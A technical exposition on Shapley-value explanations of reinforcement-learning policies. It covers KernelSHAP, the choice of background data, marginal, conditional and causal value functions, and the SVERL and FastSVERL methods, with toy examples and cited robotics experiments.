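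Unlike the gradient, these values are not zero at a saturated state, but clipping does affect them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, shows that for a linear function each attribution is the coefficient times the reading's distance from its mean. The unclipped sum $2\theta + \omega$ would therefore give 0.8 for $\theta$ and 0.4 for $\omega$. Clipping cuts the sum from 1.2 to 1, and the Shapley rule takes half of that 0.2 from each reading, leaving 0.7 and 0.3. This changes the ratio from 2:1, which matches the policy's weights, to 7:3.

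LIME with bins gave 1.4 and 0.6 for the same decision, exactly double the Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that marginal Shapley values are the average of the values calculated against each background state separately, which accounts for the factor of two. Against $(-0.4, -0.4)$, where the action is −1, the attributions are 1.4 and 0.6. Against $(0.4, 0.4)$, the explained state itself, both are 0, so the averages are 0.7 and 0.3.

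### The reference is part of the question

If the background data is instead the single state $(0.4, 0)$, the background action is 0.8. The angle there is also 0.4, so replacing $\theta$ with its background value doesn't change the action, and its attribution is 0. The angular velocity gets the whole 0.2 difference in action. The attribution of $\theta$ has gone from 0.7 to 0, although the policy, the explained state and its action are the same as before.

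Both answers are correct. The first explains why the action is 1 rather than the average of 0, and the second explains why it is 1 rather than 0.8. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes ordinary SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and points out that there may be no real input that produces the average output. The toy agent, for example, only takes the actions 1 and −1. An engineer who wants to know why a robot pushed harder than it did one stroke earlier would do better to use that earlier state as the reference.

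Merrick and Taly show how much an attribution can depend on the reference, using a model that recommends hiring every male applicant and nobody else. In their data, 90% of applicants are male. If the reference is the data, being male gets an attribution of only 0.1, because the average recommendation is already 0.9. If the reference gives every combination of features equal weight, the attribution is 0.5. Similarly, if a sensor reading stays near one value for most of an episode, its attribution will usually be small, even though the policy may depend on it completely.

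People can easily misread what an attribution is measured against. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, trained a DDPG agent to control a car's acceleration from seven readings, including its speed and the current and upcoming speed limits. The action runs from −1 for the hardest braking to 1 for the hardest acceleration. At one point in a test drive, the mean action was 0.08 and the car's speed of 21.7 metres per second had an attribution of −0.78. This attribution compares 21.7 with the speeds in the reference data, which came from the same drive. A reader might instead compare 21.7 with the speed limit of 33.3 and wonder why the car's speed counted so strongly towards braking, but the speed limit is a separate reading with its own attribution.

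Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that studies should report such choices along with their results. For a policy, this means reporting at least the number of background states and the episodes they came from. Without this information, it is unclear what a SHAP value of 0.7 means, even when its unit is known.

### KernelSHAP

The exact calculation needs $v_k(S)$ for every subset of readings, and each extra reading doubles the number of subsets. Swimmer's 8 readings have 256 subsets. A robot with 17 readings has 131,072, and one with 27 has about 134 million. Each subset needs one query per background state, except the full set, which needs only one. With five background states, explaining a single decision takes about 1,300 queries for Swimmer and about 670 million for the robot with 27 readings.

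KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, avoids most of this work by turning the calculation into a regression. To explain one action, it takes these steps:

1. Sample subsets of the readings, and write each one as a list $z$ with a 1 for every known reading and a 0 for every missing one.
2. For each subset, build artificial states that take the known readings from the explained state and the missing ones from the background data.
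3. Query the policy at these states and average the actions to get $v_k(S)$.
4. Fit the linear model $\phi_{0,k} + \sum_j \phi_{j,k} z_j$ to these averages by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The weight of a subset depends only on its size:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For Swimmer, a subset with one known reading or one missing reading has a weight of 0.125, 20 times that of a subset with four known readings. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which the software replaces with two hard constraints. The intercept must equal the mean action, and the attributions must add up to the action minus that mean. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a fit to all the subsets gives the Shapley values exactly. In the toy example, the only other subsets are $\{\theta\}$ and $\{\omega\}$, and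 the fit returns 0.7 and 0.3 with no error.

The second constraint makes the attributions add up correctly even when KernelSHAP has sampled far too few subsets, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

Lundberg and Lee present KernelSHAP as a version of LIME with different weights and no penalty on the coefficients. The different weights matter a lot for a policy because the SHAP kernel, unlike LIME's, ignores distance from the explained state. A state that keeps one of the explained state's eight Swimmer readings and takes the other seven from the opposite phase of the stroke gets the highest possible weight. SHAP therefore depends heavily on what the policy does far from the explained state, and it can give large attributions at a motor's limit, where a narrow LIME fit gives zero.

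Sampling subsets adds some error. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe how the widely used SHAP library reduces it by sampling each subset together with its complement and by taking every subset of a given size when the budget allows. Swimmer has only 254 subsets besides the empty and full ones, so there is little reason to sample them, but a robot with 27 readings has too many to evaluate them all.

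For larger problems, Musco and Witter propose Leverage SHAP, which picks a subset size uniformly at random and then picks a random subset of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large sizes more often than middle ones. With 27 readings, it draws subsets of size 1 seven times as often as subsets of size 13. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's version of KernelSHAP. They prove that the number of subsets Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of readings, and they note that later work proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well. These guarantees take $v_k$ as given, so they don't cover errors from the background data.

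### How many background states are enough?

Engelhardt and colleagues measured the error from the background data on six control tasks, with agents trained by TD3 or the related algorithm TQC. They recorded 10 episodes per task, which gave about 1,700 states for Lunar Lander and 10,000 for each of the others. They reduced these to between 1 and 100 background states by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group.

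They computed KernelSHAP values for the same 1,000 states with each background set and repeated every run five times. They used values computed with 1,000 background states as the reference. The error is the root mean squared difference from the reference over all readings and action dimensions, in units of each action's standard deviation.

The error followed a power law in the number of background states, $N$. The last column of the table gives the error at $N = 5$, estimated from the fitted power laws.

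| Task | Readings / actions | Error with sampling | Error with clustering | At $N = 5$: sampling / clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 / 2 | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| Swimmer | 8 / 2 | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.14 / 0.05 |
| Hopper | 11 / 3 | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.22 / 0.12 |
| Walker2d | 17 / 6 | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.20 / 0.13 |
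| Half Cheetah | 17 / 6 | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Ant | 27 / 8 | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.11 / 0.06 |

With random sampling, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it does for any average of independent samples. Clustering has a lower error in every task at $N = 5$. Engelhardt and colleagues say that clustering also makes the error fall faster as $N$ grows. This is true of five tasks but not of Ant, where the two methods' exponents are almost the same.

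The toy example shows why clustering helps. With one randomly sampled background state, the attributions are either 0 and 0 or 1.4 and 0.6, depending on which of the two visited states is drawn. With one cluster centre, which is the average of the two states, $(0, 0)$, the attributions are 0.7 and 0.3, exactly what both states give together. The match is exact partly because the example is so symmetrical. But for any linear policy, the mean state alone is enough, so a small background set should work well wherever a policy is close to linear. This may explain why the number of readings made so little difference in the experiment.

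In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) report, by contrast, that clustering often increases the error. They tested k-medoids, which keeps a real data point from each group instead of the group's average. Their data came from supervised learning, so the two results don't directly conflict. They recommend kernel thinning, which selects real data points whose overall distribution closely matches that of the full dataset. It often needed only a half to a third as many points as random sampling to reach the same error. Another advantage for a policy would be that the agent has visited every background state, whereas it may never have visited a k-means centre such as $(0, 0)$ in the toy example.

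Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that about five background states are enough. They set the limit for a tolerable error at the standard deviation of the SHAP values, and the error was well below it at every tested size from five upwards (they tested no size between one and five). This standard is lenient, because an error that small can still reverse the order of two readings with similar attributions, and an average over 1,000 states can hide much larger errors in some of them.

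Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used a stricter test and got less reassuring results. They explained a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 100 random background sets at each of several sizes, and compared the resulting rankings of the variables. Their score for exact order, which is 1 when two rankings match, averaged 0.43 with 100 background samples and 0.64 with 1,000. A looser score, based on whether the same variables fall in the same quarter of the ranking, was 0.87 and 0.92. The most and least important variables moved less than those in the middle. So five background states may be enough to show which readings have large attributions, but not to rank eight of them.

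An analyst can check a particular explanation without computing a much larger reference set. A marginal Shapley value is an average over background states, so Merrick and Taly use the spread of the values for individual states to put a confidence interval around the average. If the intervals for two readings overlap heavily, the order of those readings is uncertain.

Computing time is perhaps a weaker reason to keep the background set small than it seems. For 1,000 explained states, KernelSHAP took minutes on the two tasks with eight readings and hours on Walker2d, Half Cheetah and Ant. On these larger tasks, the time grew proportionally much less than the background set did. Clustering added at most a few minutes. An engineer who has time to run KernelSHAP with five background states therefore probably has time to use 50.

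The experiment shows how quickly SHAP values approach those from a larger background set. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the values can converge and still describe the agent badly. In the toy example, the two visited states are the complete background data, so the values of 0.7 and 0.3 have no sampling error. But like LIME's bin coefficients, they depend on the two unvisited states, so the policy with swapped weights gets 0.3 and 0.7 even though it behaves identically. More background data from the same agent wouldn't change either result.

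### One importance score for several actions

A full SHAP explanation of 1,000 Ant states contains 216,000 numbers, so people usually want a summary. Engelhardt and colleagues first average the absolute attributions of reading $j$ for each action dimension $k$ over $M$ explained states. They then divide by the standard deviation of that action, $\sigma_k$, and average over the $A$ action dimensions:

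$$\mathrm{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big|\phi_{j,k}^{(m)}\big|\right)$$

In the toy example, the attributions at $(-0.4, -0.4)$ are −0.7 and −0.3, and the action has a standard deviation of 1. The pooled importance is therefore 0.7 for $\theta$ and 0.3 for $\omega$. Without the absolute values, both attributions would average to zero.

Pooling hides which motor a reading affects. In the Swimmer agent, the tip's sideways velocity matters mainly for the first torque, and the second rotor's angle matters mainly for the second torque. Two such readings can get similar pooled scores, and so can a third that moderately affects both torques. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failure would disturb a particular motor needs the separate scores for each torque.

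The absolute values also hide direction, including sign reversals like the one in ORCAID's Swimmer surrogate.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. If a motor's action is almost constant, small and possibly meaningless variations in it count as much as the full swing of another motor. An analyst who knows how strongly each motor affects the robot could set the weights accordingly instead.

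### Rebuilding a flight controller from its attributions

de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, used SHAP values for a more demanding purpose, which was to recover a controller's control law. Their agent flew a simulated Cessna Citation and kept learning during the flight. In one task, it moved the ailerons and the rudder to follow a target roll rate while the aircraft flew with a sideslip angle of 13 degrees. In two others, it moved the elevator to follow a target pitch rate close to a stall. They used DeepSHAP, a faster approximation that works backwards through the layers of the network, with 200 random background samples.

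Separate attributions for each control surface were useful because the roll rate contributed up to about 1 degree to the aileron command but only a few hundredths of a degree to the rudder command.

When they plotted each reading against its SHAP values, the points lay close to straight lines. They combined the slopes into a linear controller and compared its commands with the agent's on the recorded states. The commands matched very closely in the roll task but poorly in both pitch tasks, where the agent's weights had changed by 7 to 8% during the recording. SHAP explains a fixed network, so they had used the weights from the middle of the recording. Separate explanations for shorter segments had different slopes and captured more of the agent's behaviour.

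Rebuilding the commands is a good way to catch an explanation of the wrong network, but it is a weak test of how SHAP divides credit among the readings, because SHAP values add up to the action by construction. If two readings rise and fall together, moving some of the slope from one to the other barely changes the rebuilt command.

The SHAP values don't support one of their conclusions. The target sideslip angle had an attribution of exactly zero throughout, and they suggest that the controller had learned to hold the angle without using the target. But the target stayed at 13 degrees for the whole task, so it was the same in every background sample as in every explained state. Its attribution would have been zero however strongly the network relied on it, just as $\theta$ got zero against the background state $(0.4, 0)$. They would have needed background states with a different target angle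 to find out whether the controller used the target.

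## What replaces a missing feature, and which quantity is explained

KernelSHAP fills in missing readings without regard to the known ones, but an analyst can choose a rule that uses them. In the toy example, the choice of rule can move the angle's attribution from 0.35 to 0.85 for the same decision. The analyst also has to choose whether the attributions divide up the action, the return or a prediction of the return.

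### Three rules for missing readings

Let $s$ be the explained state, $S$ the set of known readings, and $s'$ a random state from those the agent visits. The three usual rules give these value functions for action dimension $k$:

$$v_k^{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[a_k(s_S,\, s'_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_k^{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[a_k(s') \,\big|\, s'_S = s_S\big]$$

$$v_k^{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[a_k(s') \,\big|\, \mathrm{do}(s'_S = s_S)\big]$$

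KernelSHAP uses the marginal rule, which fills in the missing readings from one visited state at a time. The filled-in readings are therefore consistent with each other, but they may not fit the known readings. The conditional rule averages only over visited states that share the known readings.

The causal rule comes from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020). The "do" means that someone sets the known readings directly, so a missing reading changes only if a known one causes it to change. For example, low pressure in a compressor's tank is a sign of high demand for air, but letting air out of the tank doesn't raise demand.

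### Two policies with identical behaviour

The policy $\mathrm{clip}(3\theta, -1, 1)$ ignores the angular velocity $\omega$. It still takes the same actions as the toy policy $\mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ in both visited states, 1 at $(0.4, 0.4)$ and −1 at $(-0.4, -0.4)$.

The marginal rule queries the unvisited state $(0.4, -0.4)$, where the $2\theta + \omega$ policy outputs 0.4 and the $3\theta$ policy outputs 1. For any policy that takes these two actions in the visited states, the marginal attributions at $(0.4, 0.4)$ are

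$$\phi_\theta = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a(0.4, -0.4) - a(-0.4, 0.4)}{4}, \qquad \phi_\omega = 1 - \phi_\theta$$

The attributions therefore differ from an even split only because of the two states the agent never visits. They are 0.7 and 0.3 for the $2\theta + \omega$ policy, and 1 and 0 for the $3\theta$ policy.

Under the conditional rule, the only visited state with $\theta = 0.4$ is $(0.4, 0.4)$, so knowing $\theta$ alone gives an expected action of 1. Knowing $\omega$ alone gives the same result. Each reading gets an attribution of 0.5 for both policies, because the rule uses only visited states.

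The causal values depend on how the readings affect each other. If the angle affects the velocity, setting $\theta$ to 0.4 also brings $\omega$ to 0.4, and the expected action is 1. Setting $\omega$ does not change $\theta$, so for the $2\theta + \omega$ policy the expected action is 0.3, as under the marginal rule. The attributions are then 0.85 for $\theta$ and 0.15 for $\omega$. The table gives both attributions under each assumption.

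| Rule | $2\theta + \omega$ policy | $3\theta$ policy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal, angle affects velocity | 0.85, 0.15 | 1, 0 |
| Causal, velocity affects angle | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal, something else affects both | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Causal, each affects the other | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

### The network or the information

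The four Shapley axioms specify how to divide the credit only once someone has chosen a value function, so they can't be used to choose between these rules. The conditional rule can give $\omega$ credit in the $3\theta$ policy without violating nullity, because nullity applies only to readings that never change the value function, and under this rule learning $\omega$ raises the expected action from 0 to 1.

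In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar two-input example to prove that a feature can have a non-zero conditional Shapley value even if the function doesn't depend on it. They argue for the marginal rule because they see the thing to explain as a program, whose inputs are distinct from the real-world quantities they describe. Someone can change one input without changing the others, even if the real quantities always move together.

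This can happen by accident on a robot. Suppose the toy agent is at $(0.4, 0.4)$ and a faulty velocity sensor reports −0.4. The $2\theta + \omega$ policy drops its torque from 1 to 0.4, while the $3\theta$ policy keeps it at 1. Unlike conditional values, marginal values show that only the first policy uses this sensor.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition, and that bringing SHAP closer to the conditional expectation makes it worse.

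Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule. They argue that a change in output is uninterpretable if it comes from querying the policy at an impossible state. They also prove that, among all functions of the known readings, the conditional mean has the smallest mean squared difference from the action the policy takes given the full state. By that measure, it is the best guess about the agent's action that someone who sees only those readings can make.

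They add that guaranteeing zero credit for unused features matters little in practice, because trained networks use nearly every input to some degree. This is their weakest argument, because a network might give $\omega$ a weight of 0.001 and the conditional rule would still assign it half the credit.

The marginal and conditional rules suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failures would disturb the controller should use marginal values, because a failed sensor can produce the kind of mismatched input that the marginal rule tests. Conditional values are the right choice for finding which readings are enough to predict the agent's normal behaviour. The default settings of SHAP software make it easy to use the wrong rule for the question.

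Beechey and colleagues also consider two alternatives. The first trains a new policy for each set of readings, but that policy solves a different problem and may act nothing like the original. The second feeds the network a special value that means "missing", but a network that never saw this value in training has not learned to treat it that way.

### When readings never repeat

Conditional values are easy to compute in the toy because each reading takes only two values. Swimmer's readings are real numbers that almost never repeat. If the program accepts only exact matches, the explained state is the only stored state that matches even one of its own readings. Any single reading is then enough to determine the action, and all eight readings get equal attributions.

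The program therefore has to accept near matches or fit a model that predicts the missing readings from the known ones. Beechey and colleagues suggest training such a model on the agent's stored experience. The attributions then depend on how smooth the model is, much as LIME's depend on the kernel width. A model that memorises its training states would bring back the equal split, and one that smooths too much would fail to capture the relationships between the readings.

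Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid fitting an explicit probability model. They calculate the averages with kernels, functions that measure how similar two states are, and test their method on three continuous-control tasks. They call marginal values "off-manifold" and conditional values "on-manifold", and note that off-manifold inputs can break physical constraints such as the geometry of a robot. (Their abstract swaps the two labels, but their formulas use them in the usual way.)

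### The case for causal values

Heskes and colleagues object to both the marginal and the conditional rules. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature but in effect uses only the temperature. Marginal values give the same explanation for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Conditional values reflect the link between season and temperature, but in the same way whether the season affects the temperature or something else affects both.

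If the model is $\beta x_2$ and the expected temperature in season $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$, with both variables averaging zero, the causal values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$$

The season gets credit because it changes the temperature, although the model doesn't use the season. Heskes and colleagues support this choice with psychological theories of how people assign causes. These theories give good reason to expect that people will find the explanation natural, but they aren't evidence about what the model computes.

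They also split each causal value into a direct effect, which comes from changing the input itself, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting changes in other inputs. If the angle affects the velocity in the toy $2\theta + \omega$ policy, the angle's causal value of 0.85 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.7 and an indirect effect of 0.15. Reporting them separately would help an engineer, because only the direct effect measures how the network responds to that input.

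A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The result can therefore change when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the attributions become 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model are the same.

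For a robot, the right causal structure is often unclear. Angular velocity changes the angle over time, but an angle and a velocity measured at the same instant both result from the previous state and torque. If the two are related only through these shared causes, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones. Geometric relations are different, since moving a robot's elbow changes the position of its hand at the same instant.

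### A robot arm and a lever

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP on a real robot arm that had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. They trained the policy with DDPG in two simulators and then ran it on the arm without further training.

The policy takes eight readings: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. Three of its four actions move the shoulder, elbow and wrist. The fourth opens the gripper if its value is zero or more and closes the gripper if its value is negative. The attributions for this action explain a real number, but the robot uses only the number's sign, so a reading can have a large attribution without affecting what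 the gripper does.

The researchers recorded 15 episodes and picked three moments to explain: pushing the lever with a closed gripper, grasping it, and pulling it. These came from two episodes, and the other 13 supplied the background data. For causal SHAP, they assumed this causal order:

1. target angle
2. joint angles
3. gripper opening and the two distances
4. lever angle

They also assumed that readings in the same group affect each other.

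KernelSHAP generally attributed more to the distances than causal SHAP did, and less to the joint angles. The difference was clearest during the pull, when KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total attribution for the shoulder, elbow and gripper actions. During the grasp, however, one joint angle got about the same values from both methods, and another got a larger value from KernelSHAP for the wrist action.

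Remman and colleagues consider the causal explanations more intuitive, because the policy controls the joints and needs their positions to do so. But they also explain the difference by the joint angles' higher place in the assumed order. The experiment therefore shows how the assumed order affects the attributions, but it does not show that the policy relies on the joint angles. The distances contain much of the same information, and a network could learn to use either. Giving the network a slightly wrong joint angle, and then a slightly wrong distance, would have tested more directly which one it uses.

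Causal SHAP's results didn't always match intuition either. During the grasp, it gave the lever's angle the lowest importance overall. The researchers call this curious, since grasping the lever requires knowing its position. They suggest that causal SHAP assigned some of the angle's importance to readings earlier in the order.

The assumed causal order is probably wrong at that moment. Once the arm is pushing or pulling the lever, the arm's position affects the lever's angle. Before contact, the lever is at its random starting angle and the policy moves the arm to suit it, so the lever's angle influences the joints through the policy's earlier actions. A single causal order therefore can't describe both phases of the task.

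The researchers admit two other weaknesses. They believe the target angle has no causal connection to the other readings, but their software required them to place it somewhere in the order, so they put it first. Both methods gave it about the same attribution, which suggests the placement did little harm. The software also required them to assume that the joint angles affect the gripper's opening, which they say isn't necessarily true.

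### The action, the return or a prediction of the return

Beechey and colleagues developed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It distinguishes three things to explain: the action the agent takes (behaviour), the consequences of that action, usually the return (outcomes), and estimates of those consequences (predictions).

For behaviour, the value function is the conditional rule applied to the policy. For outcomes, it is the expected return from the explained state $s$ when the agent has only the readings in $S$:

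$$v^{\text{outcome}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\big[G \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $s_0$ the starting state. The policy $\mu_S$ acts on the partial information whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows the original policy everywhere else. For predictions, the value function averages a return estimate $\hat V$ over the visited states that match the known readings:

$$v^{\text{prediction}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s') \,\big|\, s'_S = s_S\big]$$

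The last two both concern return and are easy to confuse. A small grid from Beechey and colleagues shows the difference. The agent starts at random in state 1 or state 2, which is directly east of state 1. States 3 and 4 are north of state 2, and the goal is north of state 4. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. The policy goes east from state 1 and north from everywhere else. A move north from state 1 gives −1 but leaves the agent in place.

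The agent visits state 1 half as often as each of the others, so the visit shares are 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7. In state 1, an agent that knows neither coordinate goes east with probability 1/7. It needs seven attempts on average to leave, then three more moves to reach the goal, for an average return of $10 - 7 - 3 = 0$. If it knows the $x$-coordinate, it can infer that it is in state 1, so it goes east at once and earns 6. If it knows only the $y$-coordinate, it can't tell state 1 from state 2, so it goes east with probability 1/3 and earns 4 on average.

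The outcome attribution of $x$ is therefore 4, the average of $6 - 0$ and $6 - 4$. For $y$ it is 2, the average of $4 - 0$ and $6 - 6$. The table also gives the behaviour and prediction values for the same state, calculated from the same definitions and assuming exact return estimates.

| What is explained | Nothing known | $x$ known | $y$ known | Both known | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $y$ |
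|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going east | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Outcome: return | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |

The outcome and prediction attributions have opposite signs. Knowing $x$ helps the agent find its way out of state 1, but it lowers an observer's prediction of the return because state 1 is the furthest from the goal. The prediction is exactly right in this example, so estimation error does not explain the difference.

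In another example, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is always zero. Every square therefore gets a prediction attribution of zero. In one position, though, the agent loses unless it blocks a line, and the opponent's two marks in that line get the highest outcome attributions.

Prediction attributions can still reflect behaviour. In a dice game, Beechey and colleagues found that a die had a negative prediction attribution exactly when the best policy was to roll it again. But the definition doesn't guarantee this kind of match. In the grid, the policy relies on $x$ even though $x$ has a negative prediction attribution.

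Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies, including work on power grids and traffic signals, applied SHAP to a value function, which explains a prediction. Li and colleagues' method does the same. During training, it computes Shapley values for the critic, a network that estimates returns, and uses them to set how much weight the policy gives each state dimension. Li and colleagues report higher returns with a modest increase in running time. This suggests that the attributions are a useful training signal, but it doesn't show which state dimensions the finished policy depends on. In most actor-critic agents, including DDPG and PPO, the finished policy runs without the critic.

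### From grid moves to torques

The behaviour definition extends easily to torques by replacing the probability of an action with the mean action. For a deterministic policy, applying ordinary SHAP to the output, as Remman and colleagues did with KernelSHAP, gives the marginal version of a behaviour explanation. Beechey and colleagues don't work through a continuous example because they would have to estimate how often the agent visits each region of a continuous state space.

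Outcomes are harder to explain. Beechey and colleagues propose that an agent with missing readings should take the policy's mean action, averaged over the missing readings, and they leave the details to future work. Averaging continuous actions can make the agent fail more often than averaging the probabilities of discrete actions. Suppose a boat steers hard left around some obstacles and hard right around others, and the missing reading shows which side is clear. With discrete actions, the boat would go left half the time and right half the time and would often get past, but with a continuous rudder, the average is straight ahead, so it would hit the obstacle every time. The missing reading would then get a large outcome attribution partly because of the averaging. Picking a random visited state that matches the known readings, and using the policy's action there, would avoid this.

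Also, under this definition, the agent lacks a reading only while it is in the state being explained. On the grid, an agent that doesn't know where it is can be stuck in state 1 for several moves. In a continuous task, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it lacks the reading for a single time step. For Swimmer that is 0.04 seconds out of 40, so even a vital reading would usually have an outcome attribution close to zero. Withholding the reading for longer, or for a whole episode, would have a larger effect, but it would measure the reading's importance over that period rather than in one state.

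### Training networks to produce the attributions

Computing exact SVERL values requires evaluating every subset of readings and averaging over all states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces these calculations with neural networks. Once trained, FastSVERL produces the attributions for a state in one pass through a network, whereas KernelSHAP has to start again for each state.

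To explain behaviour, FastSVERL trains two networks. The first, $\hat\pi$, learns the conditional value function. It receives a state in which a value outside the normal range replaces each missing feature, and it tries to predict the policy's full output:

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a,\,S}\Big[\big(\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid S)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The error usually can't reach zero, because different states can look the same when features are missing. The network's best prediction is the average over those states, which is the conditional value.

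The second network, $\hat\phi$, learns the Shapley values themselves:

$$L_2 = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a,\,S}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{j \in S}\hat\phi_j(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The values $v(S)$ come from the first network, and the training procedure samples subsets in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. Afterwards, the program adds the same correction to every feature's attribution so that the attributions have the right total. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks are exact if they are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Any error in the first network carries over to the second.

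Explaining predictions uses the same design, with the return estimate in place of the action probability. Explaining outcomes requires a network that estimates the return for every combination of explained state and known features. The network can learn from new episodes in which the agent acts with features missing, or from stored experience. Learning from stored experience was quicker in the reported test, but it works only if that experience covers the states the agent would reach with features missing.

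A single-sample variant drops the first network. To estimate $v(S)$, it picks a random stored state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. In a small test, this variant halved the number of training updates and was as accurate as training on exact values. But with continuous readings, the only exact match would usually be the state being explained, so the method would give every reading the same attribution.

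### Old data and changing policies

Both networks should learn from states that the current policy visits, but sometimes only data from older policies is available. FastSVERL then gives each stored state $s_t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the older policy $\pi_t$ took there. Beechey and Şimşek say that this estimates the loss on data from the current policy, but there is a gap in the argument. The loss depends only on the state, and if the older policy gave every action some chance, the average of $w_t$ over its possible actions is exactly 1. With enough data, the weights therefore don't change how much each state counts. A proper correction would use the ratio of how often the two policies visit the state.

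The weights reduced the error in the researchers' main test, but fresh data gave better results, possibly because the limited data hardly included the older policy's rarer actions. On a small grid, the weights helped only after the researchers normalised them within each batch. Without this step, the error was larger than with no weights. The weights can't be used without modification for a deterministic DDPG policy, because such a policy has no probability density over actions.

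FastSVERL can also keep training its explanation networks while the agent learns. Beechey and Şimşek tested this on predictions, using 1 to 50 updates to these networks per agent update. With one or two updates, the error rose sharply when the agent's return was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. If the networks are updated too rarely, an engineer watching attributions during training could mistake their lag behind the agent for a change in what the agent relies on.

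### Measured errors and costs

All the FastSVERL experiments use discrete actions. Most use versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so the researchers could calculate exact values for comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour value function, the outcome value function and the outcome Shapley values, which means a typical error below 0.1. That is small compared with returns that range from −2 to 1, but it could still change the order of features with similar attributions.

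In a separate grid task, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. The largest Mastermind game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Explaining one of its states exactly would require evaluating about 69 billion feature subsets, but the two behaviour networks converged after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates. Two smaller games, with 24 and 30 features, took about as many updates. Beechey and Şimşek didn't record running times, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for KernelSHAP on robot tasks.

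The results also don't show that the attributions in the large games are accurate. The researchers could measure only the training loss, which they acknowledge isn't the same as the error. They treat a Shapley loss of zero as a sign that the second network has learned to explain the first, but when three or more features interact, even exact Shapley values generally leave some loss. For outcomes, the final loss rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. The increase could reflect worse approximation, stronger interactions or the larger rewards in the longer game.

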